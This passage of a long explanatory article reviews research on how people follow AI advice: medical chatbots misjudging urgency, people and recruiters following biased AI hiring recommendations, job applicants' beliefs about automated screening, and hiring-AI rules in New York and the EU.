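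OpenAI did not mention the Mount Sinai study or a retest on its public cases in either announcement, so it is unclear whether the changes fixed the asthma error or the crisis banner. Results on other cases are encouraging but not perfect. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

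### What a user could have known

TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* describes a family who nearly let a father sleep through a stroke and who credit ChatGPT with stopping them. They would have good reason to trust it afterwards. But a correct answer about a stroke is little evidence that ChatGPT will be right about an asthma attack that is slowly getting worse, and the family couldn't learn this from either answer.

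Users are unlikely to learn the difference from ordinary experience, because few people have several medical emergencies of different kinds. In the experiments with misleading assistants, people who had repeatedly seen an assistant proved right were especially likely to follow its first wrong answer. A family whose chatbot recognized a stroke would be in a similar position if the chatbot later misjudged a different emergency.

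There is little evidence for a general rule that people could learn instead, such as that chatbots may underestimate illnesses that are getting worse. That rule rests mainly on one asthma scenario, and the six models in the Australian experiment always sent the ketoacidosis patient with test results to the emergency department. Users can't be blamed for not knowing exactly where these systems fail, because researchers with hundreds of responses still can't say.

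No lay users took part in the ChatGPT Health test, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. A man with long-standing asthma might know that four puffs without relief is a warning sign and go to hospital anyway, or he might be glad to be told he could wait. He might also leave out the inhaler, or write back an hour later that he felt worse and get different advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that patients act on AI medical advice regardless of its quality, but they base this on the study of GPT-3's answers, which measured only what people intended to do.

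One reviewer also doubted that people in a real emergency would consult a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance. The reviewer is probably right about many strokes and severe allergic reactions, which ChatGPT Health handled well. People may be more likely to ask a chatbot when they aren't sure they have an emergency, as with a worsening asthma attack or the early signs of ketoacidosis.

### The cost of too much doubt

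A user who hears about the asthma case might decide to ignore chatbots or to treat every reassuring answer as suspect. Both policies have drawbacks, and the psychiatric test gives a rough idea of how many unnecessary emergency visits the second could cause. The chatbots recommended something less than immediate care in about 1,060 responses, and 23 of those concerned emergencies. If everyone who got such an answer had gone to the emergency department anyway, there would have been about 45 unnecessary visits for each emergency caught. A quarter of the cases in that test were emergencies. The share is surely much lower in ordinary use, so there would be more unnecessary visits per emergency caught.

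Ignoring warnings is riskier for the patient. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of research on triage software, describes a study in which 53% of the patients whom the software classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have rejected good advice, but others may have got help elsewhere or recognized a false alarm. None of the reviewed studies reported serious harm that its researchers attributed to the software.

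Patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI symptom checker, according to a study summarized by Xi (2026) for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. The study covered both what patients intended to do and what they then did.

AI can also outperform doctors at diagnosis, so it is wrong to assume that a doctor's diagnosis is always more reliable. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult published cases, compared with 36% for general doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

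The comparison left out the specialists or teams who usually handle such difficult cases, according to Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The same article says that much of the improvement came from the underlying models rather than from Microsoft's panel. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that a simulation can't establish whether patients would do better, and that Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

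MAI-DxO could also ask for more information and order tests, which a person typing at home can't do. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee the right advice about how quickly to act. ChatGPT Health correctly identified one patient's asthma attack and the other's ketoacidosis, but misjudged how long they could wait.

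## People who followed biased hiring recommendations

A reviewer may find nothing to object to in a biased hiring recommendation, because the recommended person is often qualified for the job. The harm lies in who gets recommended across many vacancies. By contrast, a doctor can judge whether a chatbot's advice about a single asthma attack is safe by reading it.

Companies usually rely on human review to catch such problems. The University of Washington cites a survey in which four out of five organizations that hire with the help of AI said a person always looks at an application before they turn it down. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct racial bias in AI recommendations, and found that participants followed the biased recommendations most of the time.

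### Five résumés in four minutes

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific and obtained usable data from 528 of them, who completed 1,526 screening tasks. Participants screened applicants either for highly paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer, or for low-paid ones, such as housekeeper or usher. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview.

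Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate, whose work history suited a different occupation, helped disguise the study's purpose, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him. In the remaining tasks, participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they picked either two white men and one non-white man or the reverse. The main result is how often they picked two white men.

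The résumés signalled race through names, such as Gary O'Brien for a white candidate, and through roles in student groups, such as treasurer of an Asian student union. White candidates' groups had no stated race, because a "white student union" might have suggested white supremacism and made the candidates look worse.

To match the candidates on quality, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o write eight work histories for each occupation. Forty people rated how qualified each applicant seemed, without seeing names. The researchers kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. Each history got only about five ratings, so the matching was approximate. For home health aides, even the four most similar histories differed noticeably.

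Participants saw a green tick beside each recommended candidate and a red cross beside the others. No AI produced these recommendations during the experiment. The researchers set them in advance, which let them control the amount of bias, and used six conditions:

- no recommendation
- a neutral one, with a tick for one white and one non-white candidate
- a severe bias towards white candidates, with ticks for both white men and neither of the others
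- a severe bias towards non-white candidates
- a moderate bias towards white candidates, at rates the researchers had measured by having three real language models rank résumés
- the same moderate bias reversed

Each participant began with no recommendation and then saw a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased one in random order.

### How closely people followed

The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often people chose mostly white candidates. The figures for people are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

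| Recommendation | AI, highly paid jobs | People, highly paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
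| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

For highly paid jobs, the moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and people chose a white majority 75% of the time. This close match suggests that people copied the AI, but it doesn't prove that they followed every recommendation. In each severe condition, every recommendation favoured the same group, so the results are easier to interpret. When all the recommendations favoured white candidates for highly paid jobs, 90% of choices did too, compared with 49% when there was no AI.

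Some people did override the AI, and the match in the moderate condition leaves room for that. Suppose each moderately biased recommendation backed one group, and people followed it as often as they followed the severe ones. They would then have chosen a white majority in

0.74 × 90% + 0.26 × 9% ≈ 69%

of tasks, which is not far from the 75% observed. The evidence on moderate bias is also weaker. In low-paid jobs, for example, the difference between 54% after a neutral recommendation and 70% after one that moderately favoured white candidates could be due to chance.

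Lead author Kyra Wilson said in the university's announcement that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". The results are arguably worse than that, because people followed between 85% and 91% of the severe recommendations, even though an AI that picks both white men and neither of the other candidates is about as obviously biased as a single list can be.

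Participants had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations. The four candidates were about equally qualified and one had to be left out, so participants could use the ticks to break the tie without choosing anyone worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. In the experiments with misleading assistants, bare hints changed few confident answers. People probably resist a recommendation more when they have a strong opinion of their own, which the matched résumés made unlikely.

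### A pattern that no single list reveals

It is hard to say which of these recommendations were wrong, because every recommended candidate could do the job. The error was in the overall pattern, and each participant saw only one severely biased list and one moderately biased list.

One list is poor evidence of bias, even if it looks suspicious. If two of the four qualified candidates are white men and two are non-white men, there are six possible pairs, and two of them contain only one group. A fair system that picked at random would therefore recommend two people from the same group a third of the time. Five all-white lists in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of a fair system producing them is (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776.

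Moderate bias takes longer to detect. If a system favoured white candidates on 74% of its lists, a recruiter would need about 30 lists to have a good chance of telling this apart from an even split. The recruiter would also have to record every candidate's race and know that the candidates were equally qualified, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

Smaller biases are beyond anyone's personal experience. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call applicants for a phone screening. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically white or typically Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the white applicant in 953 of those and only to the Black applicant in 443. The gap in callback rates was

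(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Recruiters never see the same applicant under two names, so they can't make this comparison.

With enough real hiring records, analysts can also find disparities that someone reviewing a single application would not see. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the outcomes adversely affected their group by US employment discrimination standards. Such a disparity doesn't prove that the software treated equally qualified people differently, but it gives a company reason to investigate.

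The direction of bias can change too. Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. The moderate bias in Wilson's experiment was much larger, partly because the two teams measured different things. Wilson and colleagues counted who made the top 10% of a ranking, where small differences in score can decide who gets in, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each applicant.

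The newer results make it doubtful that Wilson's moderate condition reflects how biased today's chatbots are. They don't weaken the finding that people followed recommendations biased in either direction. A reviewer who has learned that AI favours white men might look for the wrong bias.

### Who was swayed

Wilson and colleagues looked for traits that made people more or less likely to follow the AI. Experience of hiring or managing people made no detectable difference, and neither did having heard about AI in hiring. People's beliefs about race and status didn't help predict their choices either. These analyses were exploratory, and the result for people with a little management experience may not hold for career recruiters.

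People who called the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant tended to be less swayed by them, but not always. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for highly paid jobs, people who rated its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority than without AI. Only about 8% of participants, or some 40 people, gave that rating. They were spread across two kinds of job and two directions of bias, so the 45-point figure may be based on the choices of about ten people.

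Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were better at resisting a severe bias when it matched the stereotype of white people in highly paid jobs and non-white people in low-paid ones. Their choices changed by an average of 4 points, compared with 49 points when the bias went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar kind of bias more easily. But participants rated the importance of the recommendations after the task, so some may have called them unimportant because they had already decided to ignore them.

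### What the association test changed

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and others took it afterwards. In this test, people press keys to sort words and faces or names into categories as fast as they can. People who are faster when white faces and words like "capable" have the same key than when Black faces and those words do are said to associate white people with high status. Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

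The university's announcement said that bias dropped 13% when people took the test first. More precisely, those who did were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for highly paid jobs. For Asian candidates, the main change was a similar drop in how often people favoured them for low-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the separate comparisons was, so the 13 points are only a rough estimate.

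It is also unclear whether the test helped people resist the AI. The 13 points are an average over all six conditions, including the one with no recommendation. The researchers found no sign that the test's effect on stereotyped choices depended on the recommendation (p = 0.62), though a comparison that ignored the type of job came closer to significance (p = 0.058). The test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without making them better at spotting a biased system.

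The result also doesn't show that bias training works. The test took about five minutes, and participants did the two tasks in one sitting, so nobody knows how long any effect would last. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. The test may simply have drawn their attention to race, and some of them may have guessed what the experiment was about.

### Online volunteers and real recruiters

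The participants in the study described in Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) were members of the public earning $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, although the headline calls them recruiters. Their choices didn't affect whether anyone got or lost a job, and they didn't have to justify those choices to a manager, a rejected applicant or a court. The instructions also said that the researchers wanted to know whether AI could make hiring more efficient, which may have encouraged participants to use it.

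Some participants may have been careless. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 tasks, or 15%. The researchers removed those tasks, but someone who copied the AI's two ticks and picked a third person at random would have avoided the unqualified candidate two times in three. Those choices would still count as following the AI, even though the participant had barely read the résumés. Busy recruiters may take the same shortcut, but an online experiment can't show how often.

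All the candidates were men, so the results don't cover gender bias or the particular disadvantages that Black women, for example, might face. Participants saw simple ticks and crosses, whereas some hiring software gives scores or written reasons. Written reasons might expose a bad recommendation or make it more persuasive.

Participants in the experiment could read the résumés of people the AI had rejected, which made its mistakes easier to correct than they often are at work. A recruiter who looks only at a filtered shortlist cannot consider a good candidate who isn't on it.

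### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI to recruit staff. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But they described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, filter applications and summarize interviews. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shaped the information the recruiters used to make their decisions.

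A recruiter whose AI tool did the first screening said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom it filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants her system had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the system did only what she told it. The system may have followed only her instructions, but she can't tell from that whether it applied them correctly to the other 85%.

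Errors can enter the hiring process before anyone applies. A director of recruitment said his team used an AI-written scoring guide without checking it properly. One item, about seventh on the list, didn't belong there, but nobody noticed, and candidates were ranked inappropriately as a result. A reviewer who carefully compared each candidate with that guide would only have applied the mistake more consistently.

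Not all recruiters delegated so much to AI. One didn't trust it at all for screening, and another didn't want it used in interviews. Some had become suspicious of résumés that looked too perfect, which they took as a sign of AI use. They relied more on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks", which can bring in their own biases.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found the other three participants through personal contacts and referrals. They didn't watch the recruiters work or check the AI's output, so the summaries and filters that recruiters left unchecked may often have been good. The recruiters' accounts do show that people can feel responsible for a decision without checking the information behind it.

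### When recruiters corrected the software

The best evidence that recruiters can correct a system comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. For each job, software first offers them a list of 100 candidates, which they can look through or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*.

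The selection ratio is the share of women in the database who were selected divided by the share of men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected, and 0.71 means that women were 71% as likely as men.

| Candidates | Women's chance of selection relative to men's |
|---|---|
| *Jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list* | |
| The AI's top picks | 0.71 |
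| People contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted | 0.85 |
| *Jobs where recruiters skipped the list* | |
| Everyone contacted | 0.81 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list contacted a more balanced group than the AI's top picks, partly because of whom they chose from the list and partly because their own searches turned up people outside it. They also looked at far more candidates than Wilson's participants, viewing about 106 CVs for each job and contacting about 23 people.

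The recruiters probably didn't do this by spotting the bias, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender, although a CV can still contain clues. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted varied shortlists, and found that these became more balanced as recruiters examined candidates more closely. People can apparently reduce a bias they haven't noticed if they judge the applicants themselves and can look beyond the software's suggestions.

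The study leaves some doubt about whether the AI's list caused the better balance. Recruiters chose which jobs to use it for, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. This doesn't affect the comparison between the AI's top picks and the people recruiters contacted for the same jobs. The ratios compare women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for each vacancy, so a ratio closer to 1 isn't always more accurate. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data.

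### Overriding good advice as well as bad

A large experiment with professionals shows that human review can fail even when people often reject the AI's advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The human resources staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and the staff earned more if the applicants they chose had done better. The banking staff made similar decisions about lending money.

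Some participants had no AI, while others got advice from one of two systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" system used both, and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed both systems equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Participants tended to favour women without AI and men with the generic system, but the gender gap disappeared with the fair system. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to choose applicants they preferred.

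Yet participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. So they relied too little on a system that was usually right about performance, but it still shifted their choices towards men.

These results also complicate Wilson's finding that participants followed the AI's recommendations very closely. Wilson's participants had to choose between nearly equal candidates. Gaudeul's professionals had money at stake, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals had reasons of their own to disagree with the AI.

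Automation bias can also grow as an AI improves, leaving reviewers less prepared for the errors that remain. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied how good their AI's predictions were. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

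Giving people more discretion doesn't always improve hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes a study of job tests at 15 service firms. Managers who made more exceptions to the test results tended to make worse hires. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. Applicants who would rather have a person decide may get a less consistent decision, even if they consider it fairer.

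To find out whether its reviewers help, a company would have to compare their decisions with and without AI and check whether they follow its recommendations more for some groups of applicants than for others. The reviewers also need to know how their decisions turned out. The professionals in Gaudeul's study complained that they couldn't judge the AI because they got no feedback on its performance or their own, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. At Jobindex, recruiters could see whether the people they contacted were interested in the job, but rarely learned who was hired.

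## What job applicants know and want from automated screening

A recruiter who doubts an AI's ranking can check the résumés, but applicants see only the result, usually a short rejection or no reply. They can rarely tell from this whether an AI was involved, why the application failed, or how often the system turns away people who could do the job. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) points out that human recruiters rarely explain their decisions either.

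Many applicants believe that AI has judged them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers whether AI had ever evaluated them. Three quarters said yes, and the rest split almost evenly between "no" and "not sure". Nobody checked the answers against employers' records, so some who said yes may have been guessing.

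Guesses like these can easily be wrong. One of Bhattacharya and Verbert's participants, a senior staff engineer who had managed people, was rejected three times for a manager's job. The engineer wrote to the hiring manager on LinkedIn and learned that a recruiter had misunderstood the job title and assumed the engineer had no management experience. Without that reply, the engineer could reasonably have blamed an algorithm.

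### Keywords, word clouds and forced smiles

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers between June and September 2024. Several believed employers' software scans for particular words. One used a word cloud generator to find the most common words in job descriptions, then put them in cover letters. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. A third tailored her résumé because she was sure employers used keyword filters.

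Participants also thought that software was less forgiving than people. One said that a human might overlook bad formatting in a résumé, but AI would "only go by certain rules, certain keywords". Another described being "gone in a second" for not using a certain word often enough, with no chance to reach a person who might see the application in context. Some worried that the software assessed layout or images, but they could not check whether it did.

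Applicants have to guess even more about recorded interviews, in which they answer set questions on camera with no interviewer present and software may score the answers. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed discussions of these interviews on 11 Reddit forums and interviewed 17 people who had taken at least one. Applicants often didn't know whether the system assessed their facial expressions and eye contact or only their words. One still didn't know afterwards whether a human had watched the video.

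Nine of the 17 said they had deliberately used keywords, and five had exaggerated their energy or expressions, for example by forcing a smile. One woman described her approach as "Calm face, solid voice, keywords on cue." Others were disappointed to get a fixed list of questions, because the employer had advertised an "AI" interview and they had expected something like ChatGPT. One of them realized that the AI might be scoring answers in the background, and would have liked to know that beforehand.

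Neither study can show how common these beliefs are. The samples were small, and forums where people complain about recruitment attract frustrated applicants. The researchers also didn't compare the beliefs with what the employers' software did, so they couldn't tell whether the tactics worked.

### Which theories hold up

*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination lawsuit against a company that supplies hiring software to thousands of employers. In that case, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a tool called Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the score is pending or it can't produce one.

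The keyword theory is therefore partly right. An applicant who has a skill the employer wants but leaves it off the résumé may get a lower rating. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in which 88% of executives agreed that employers screen out qualified people whose résumés don't match the job description exactly. But nothing in the court's description suggests that the tool counts how often a word appears, so repeating the most common words may achieve nothing. ChatGPT can suggest skills that a job probably requires, but it has no information about how a particular employer has set up its software.

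AI tools that applicants use to get past automated screening can also introduce errors. LinkedIn's writing tool repeatedly generated text falsely stating that one of the blind and low-vision participants could program in Java. The participant caught the mistake because it concerned their own skills, but an applicant who didn't read the text closely could have sent it to employers.

The belief that software rejects applicants before any human sees them is harder to judge. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions, but the court order quotes the company's website as promising to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In recruitment, "dispositioning" means giving applicants a final status, such as rejected. The judge, Rita Lin, also reasoned that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone by itself. If a recruiter reads only the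 applications rated "strong", someone rated "low" has no chance of an interview, even though the recruiter made the choice.

A fast or automatic rejection email is weak evidence that an employer used AI. A person may have made the decision and left the software to send the message, or a simple rule may have excluded everyone without a required licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that applicants in the lawsuit reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is one side's argument, and the features could still have affected how often applicants were rejected. But if the account is accurate, applicants couldn't tell from the outcome whether an employer had used the features.

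Whether a screening system analyses faces depends on the product. One autistic Reddit user believed that Workday's screening evaluates facial expressions, eye contact and body language. The three Workday features at issue in the lawsuit compare applications with vacancies or find past applicants for recruiters, and the court documents do not describe them as analysing video. However, Workday lets employers connect to other companies' tools. The worry has some basis elsewhere, since Sakib and colleagues mention a lawsuit that accused a large company of secretly using AI to analyse applicants' expressions and give them an "employability score". An applicant who forces a smile for software that reads only a transcript gains nothing and may look strange to a human viewer.

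Applicants have no way to test some of their theories. After interviews followed by silence, a few Reddit users concluded that the employer wanted data to train an AI and wasn't really hiring. But the employer might also have cancelled the vacancy or found a stronger candidate. Another user got no replies when they wrote their answers alone and got callbacks after polishing them with AI, but those applications may have differed in other ways. A test would require many applications identical except for one detail, like the thousands of matched pairs researchers used to measure name bias in language models.

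### Eight choices between two systems

Applicants in the interview studies often asked for modest things, such as a list of what the system assesses or a reason for their rejection. In a separate test with 180 people, Sakib and colleagues found that letting applicants edit their answers made them feel more in control. But people asked about one improvement at a time may want all of them, so their answers don't show which improvement matters most to them.

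Wang and colleagues therefore used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features rather than rating each feature separately. Participants saw two hiring systems side by side and chose the one they would rather have evaluate them. They did this eight times, with new systems each time. The systems differed in six ways:

- who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who had passed an AI screen, or a human who received the AI's suggestions
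- how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected: about 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants got a meaningful explanation
- whether they could ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human would review a rejection on request, which the researchers call an appeal
- whether an independent auditor checked the system for bias

A computer set each feature at random. Systems with an appeal were therefore, on average, like those without one in every other respect, so a difference in how often people chose them must come from the appeal. People chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without:

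0.579 − 0.423 = 0.156

The average marginal component effect measures how much changing one feature of a system changes the probability that people choose it, averaged over the combinations of the other features. An effect of 0.156 means that people chose a system about 16 percentage points more often when it offered an appeal.

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
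| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +0.156 |
| Human option from the start | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Having a human decide mattered to applicants about as much as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. The audit mattered least, possibly because it looks for patterns across groups and gives a rejected applicant nothing to use.

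People also valued a human decision after an AI screen almost as much as a human decision based on AI suggestions. The difference matters a lot to a wrongly rejected applicant, because a human can't reconsider anyone the AI has already screened out. The small preference for AI suggestions over an AI screen (0.030) did not grow detectably when the system made more errors. Participants may have wanted a person involved whether or not that person could help them, or they may not have noticed the difference.

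### What one pair of systems shows

The paper reproduces one of the choices. In simpler words, it looked like this:

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Applicant can ask for a human at the outset | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant can appeal to a human | Yes | Yes |
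| Outside audit for bias | No | No |

The last three features are the same in both systems, so they cancel out. System B gains 0.287 from the human decision and 0.128 from the explanation, while system A gains 0.285 from its lower error rate. If the effects simply add up, B's advantage is

0.287 + 0.128 − 0.285 = 0.130

If the two systems were identical, each would be chosen half the time. An advantage of 0.130 therefore implies that about 63% of people would choose B over A. This is a rough prediction from the averages, not a count of how people answered.

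If it is right, most people would choose B, which wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants as A, even though A also lets them ask for a human from the start. The error rates describe each whole system, so B makes these extra mistakes even with a human involved. This looks like a form of algorithm aversion, although an applicant may reasonably care about more than the chance of getting through.

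Wang and colleagues warn that the average effects are not rates at which people would trade one feature for another. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections changes the probability that people choose a system by about 0.014, so an explanation seems to have about the same average effect as nine points. This does not show that any one applicant would accept nine more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified people in return for an explanation. An average also combines which system people prefer with how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of people slightly disliked a feature and 40% badly wanted it, the average effect could be positive even though most people would rather do without it.

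### Why more errors did not make appeals more attractive

An appeal should be more useful when a screening system makes more mistakes. If appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they would reinstate 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. If applicants want appeals because they correct mistakes, the option to appeal should influence their choices more at the higher error rate.

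The effect of an appeal changed by only 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates. A small study can miss a real difference, so the researchers decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible, then checked whether the plausible range for the true change fell within that limit. For appeals, the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, so a large increase is unlikely. The intervals for the bias audit and the human option from the start also fell within the limit.

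Participants preferred systems with lower error rates, choosing 64% of those with an error rate of 10%, 50% of those with 20% and 36% of those with 30%. But they did not value appeals more when there were more wrongful rejections to correct.

One explanation is that applicants value fair treatment for its own sake. However accurate the system is, an appeal gives them a chance to be heard and shows that the employer takes them seriously. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. Other research found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustment was too small to improve the result much.

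The other explanation is that applicants misjudge what an appeal can fix. They may not have realized that when a system makes three times as many errors, appeals have three times as many mistakes to correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that people might also expect appeals to work less well when a system is very inaccurate, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate implies. Participants knew that a human would review the rejection, but not how often such reviews succeed.

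The experiment can't separate these explanations, and each may be true of some applicants. If applicants don't consider how often appeals succeed, an employer could win their approval with a review that almost never changes a decision. Telling participants the success rate would help to show whether they valued getting errors corrected or only being heard.

The result for human involvement was less clear. The effect was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. If anything, it fell as the error rate rose, whereas under the error-correction explanation it should have risen. But the decline was not significant in a second statistical model.

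Real applicants don't know the error rate, so they might give even more weight to visible features, such as a human decision-maker, or they might assume the worst about any AI. Participants also spent only about five minutes on the experiment on average, and appealing took no time or effort. They had to choose one of the two systems, whereas a real applicant can refuse to apply but usually can't choose how they are assessed.

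Some people apply to employers whose methods they dislike. On five-point scales, participants rated employers' right to use AI in this way at 2.85 and their own intention to apply at 3.24. About 8% doubted that right but still intended to apply. A large number of applications therefore doesn't show that people accept an employer's screening.

### What employers must tell applicants

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgment in hiring. At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city and list the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The employer must also have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*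 (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation.

The notice would give applicants some of the information they now guess at. But the law doesn't entitle them to know why they were rejected or what share of qualified people the tool wrongly rejects. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, although Wang and colleagues note that the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. New York therefore guarantees the audit, which had the smallest effect in the experiment, but not the human option, which had nearly twice that effect.

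The European Union gives applicants stronger rights in some cases. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where an exception allows such a decision in hiring, the applicant can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The employer must also disclose that it uses such decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved. If a recruiter approved the rejection, however, an employer may argue that software didn't make the decision alone and that the rule doesn't apply. The earlier experiments on biased recommendations show that such approval can be a weak safeguard.

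The EU's AI Act would cover more of these cases. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Employers must tell applicants when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. They may therefore not all bind employers yet, but applicants' data protection rights already apply.

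None of these rules requires employers to give applicants the error rates that Wang's participants saw, and employers may not know those rates themselves.

### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

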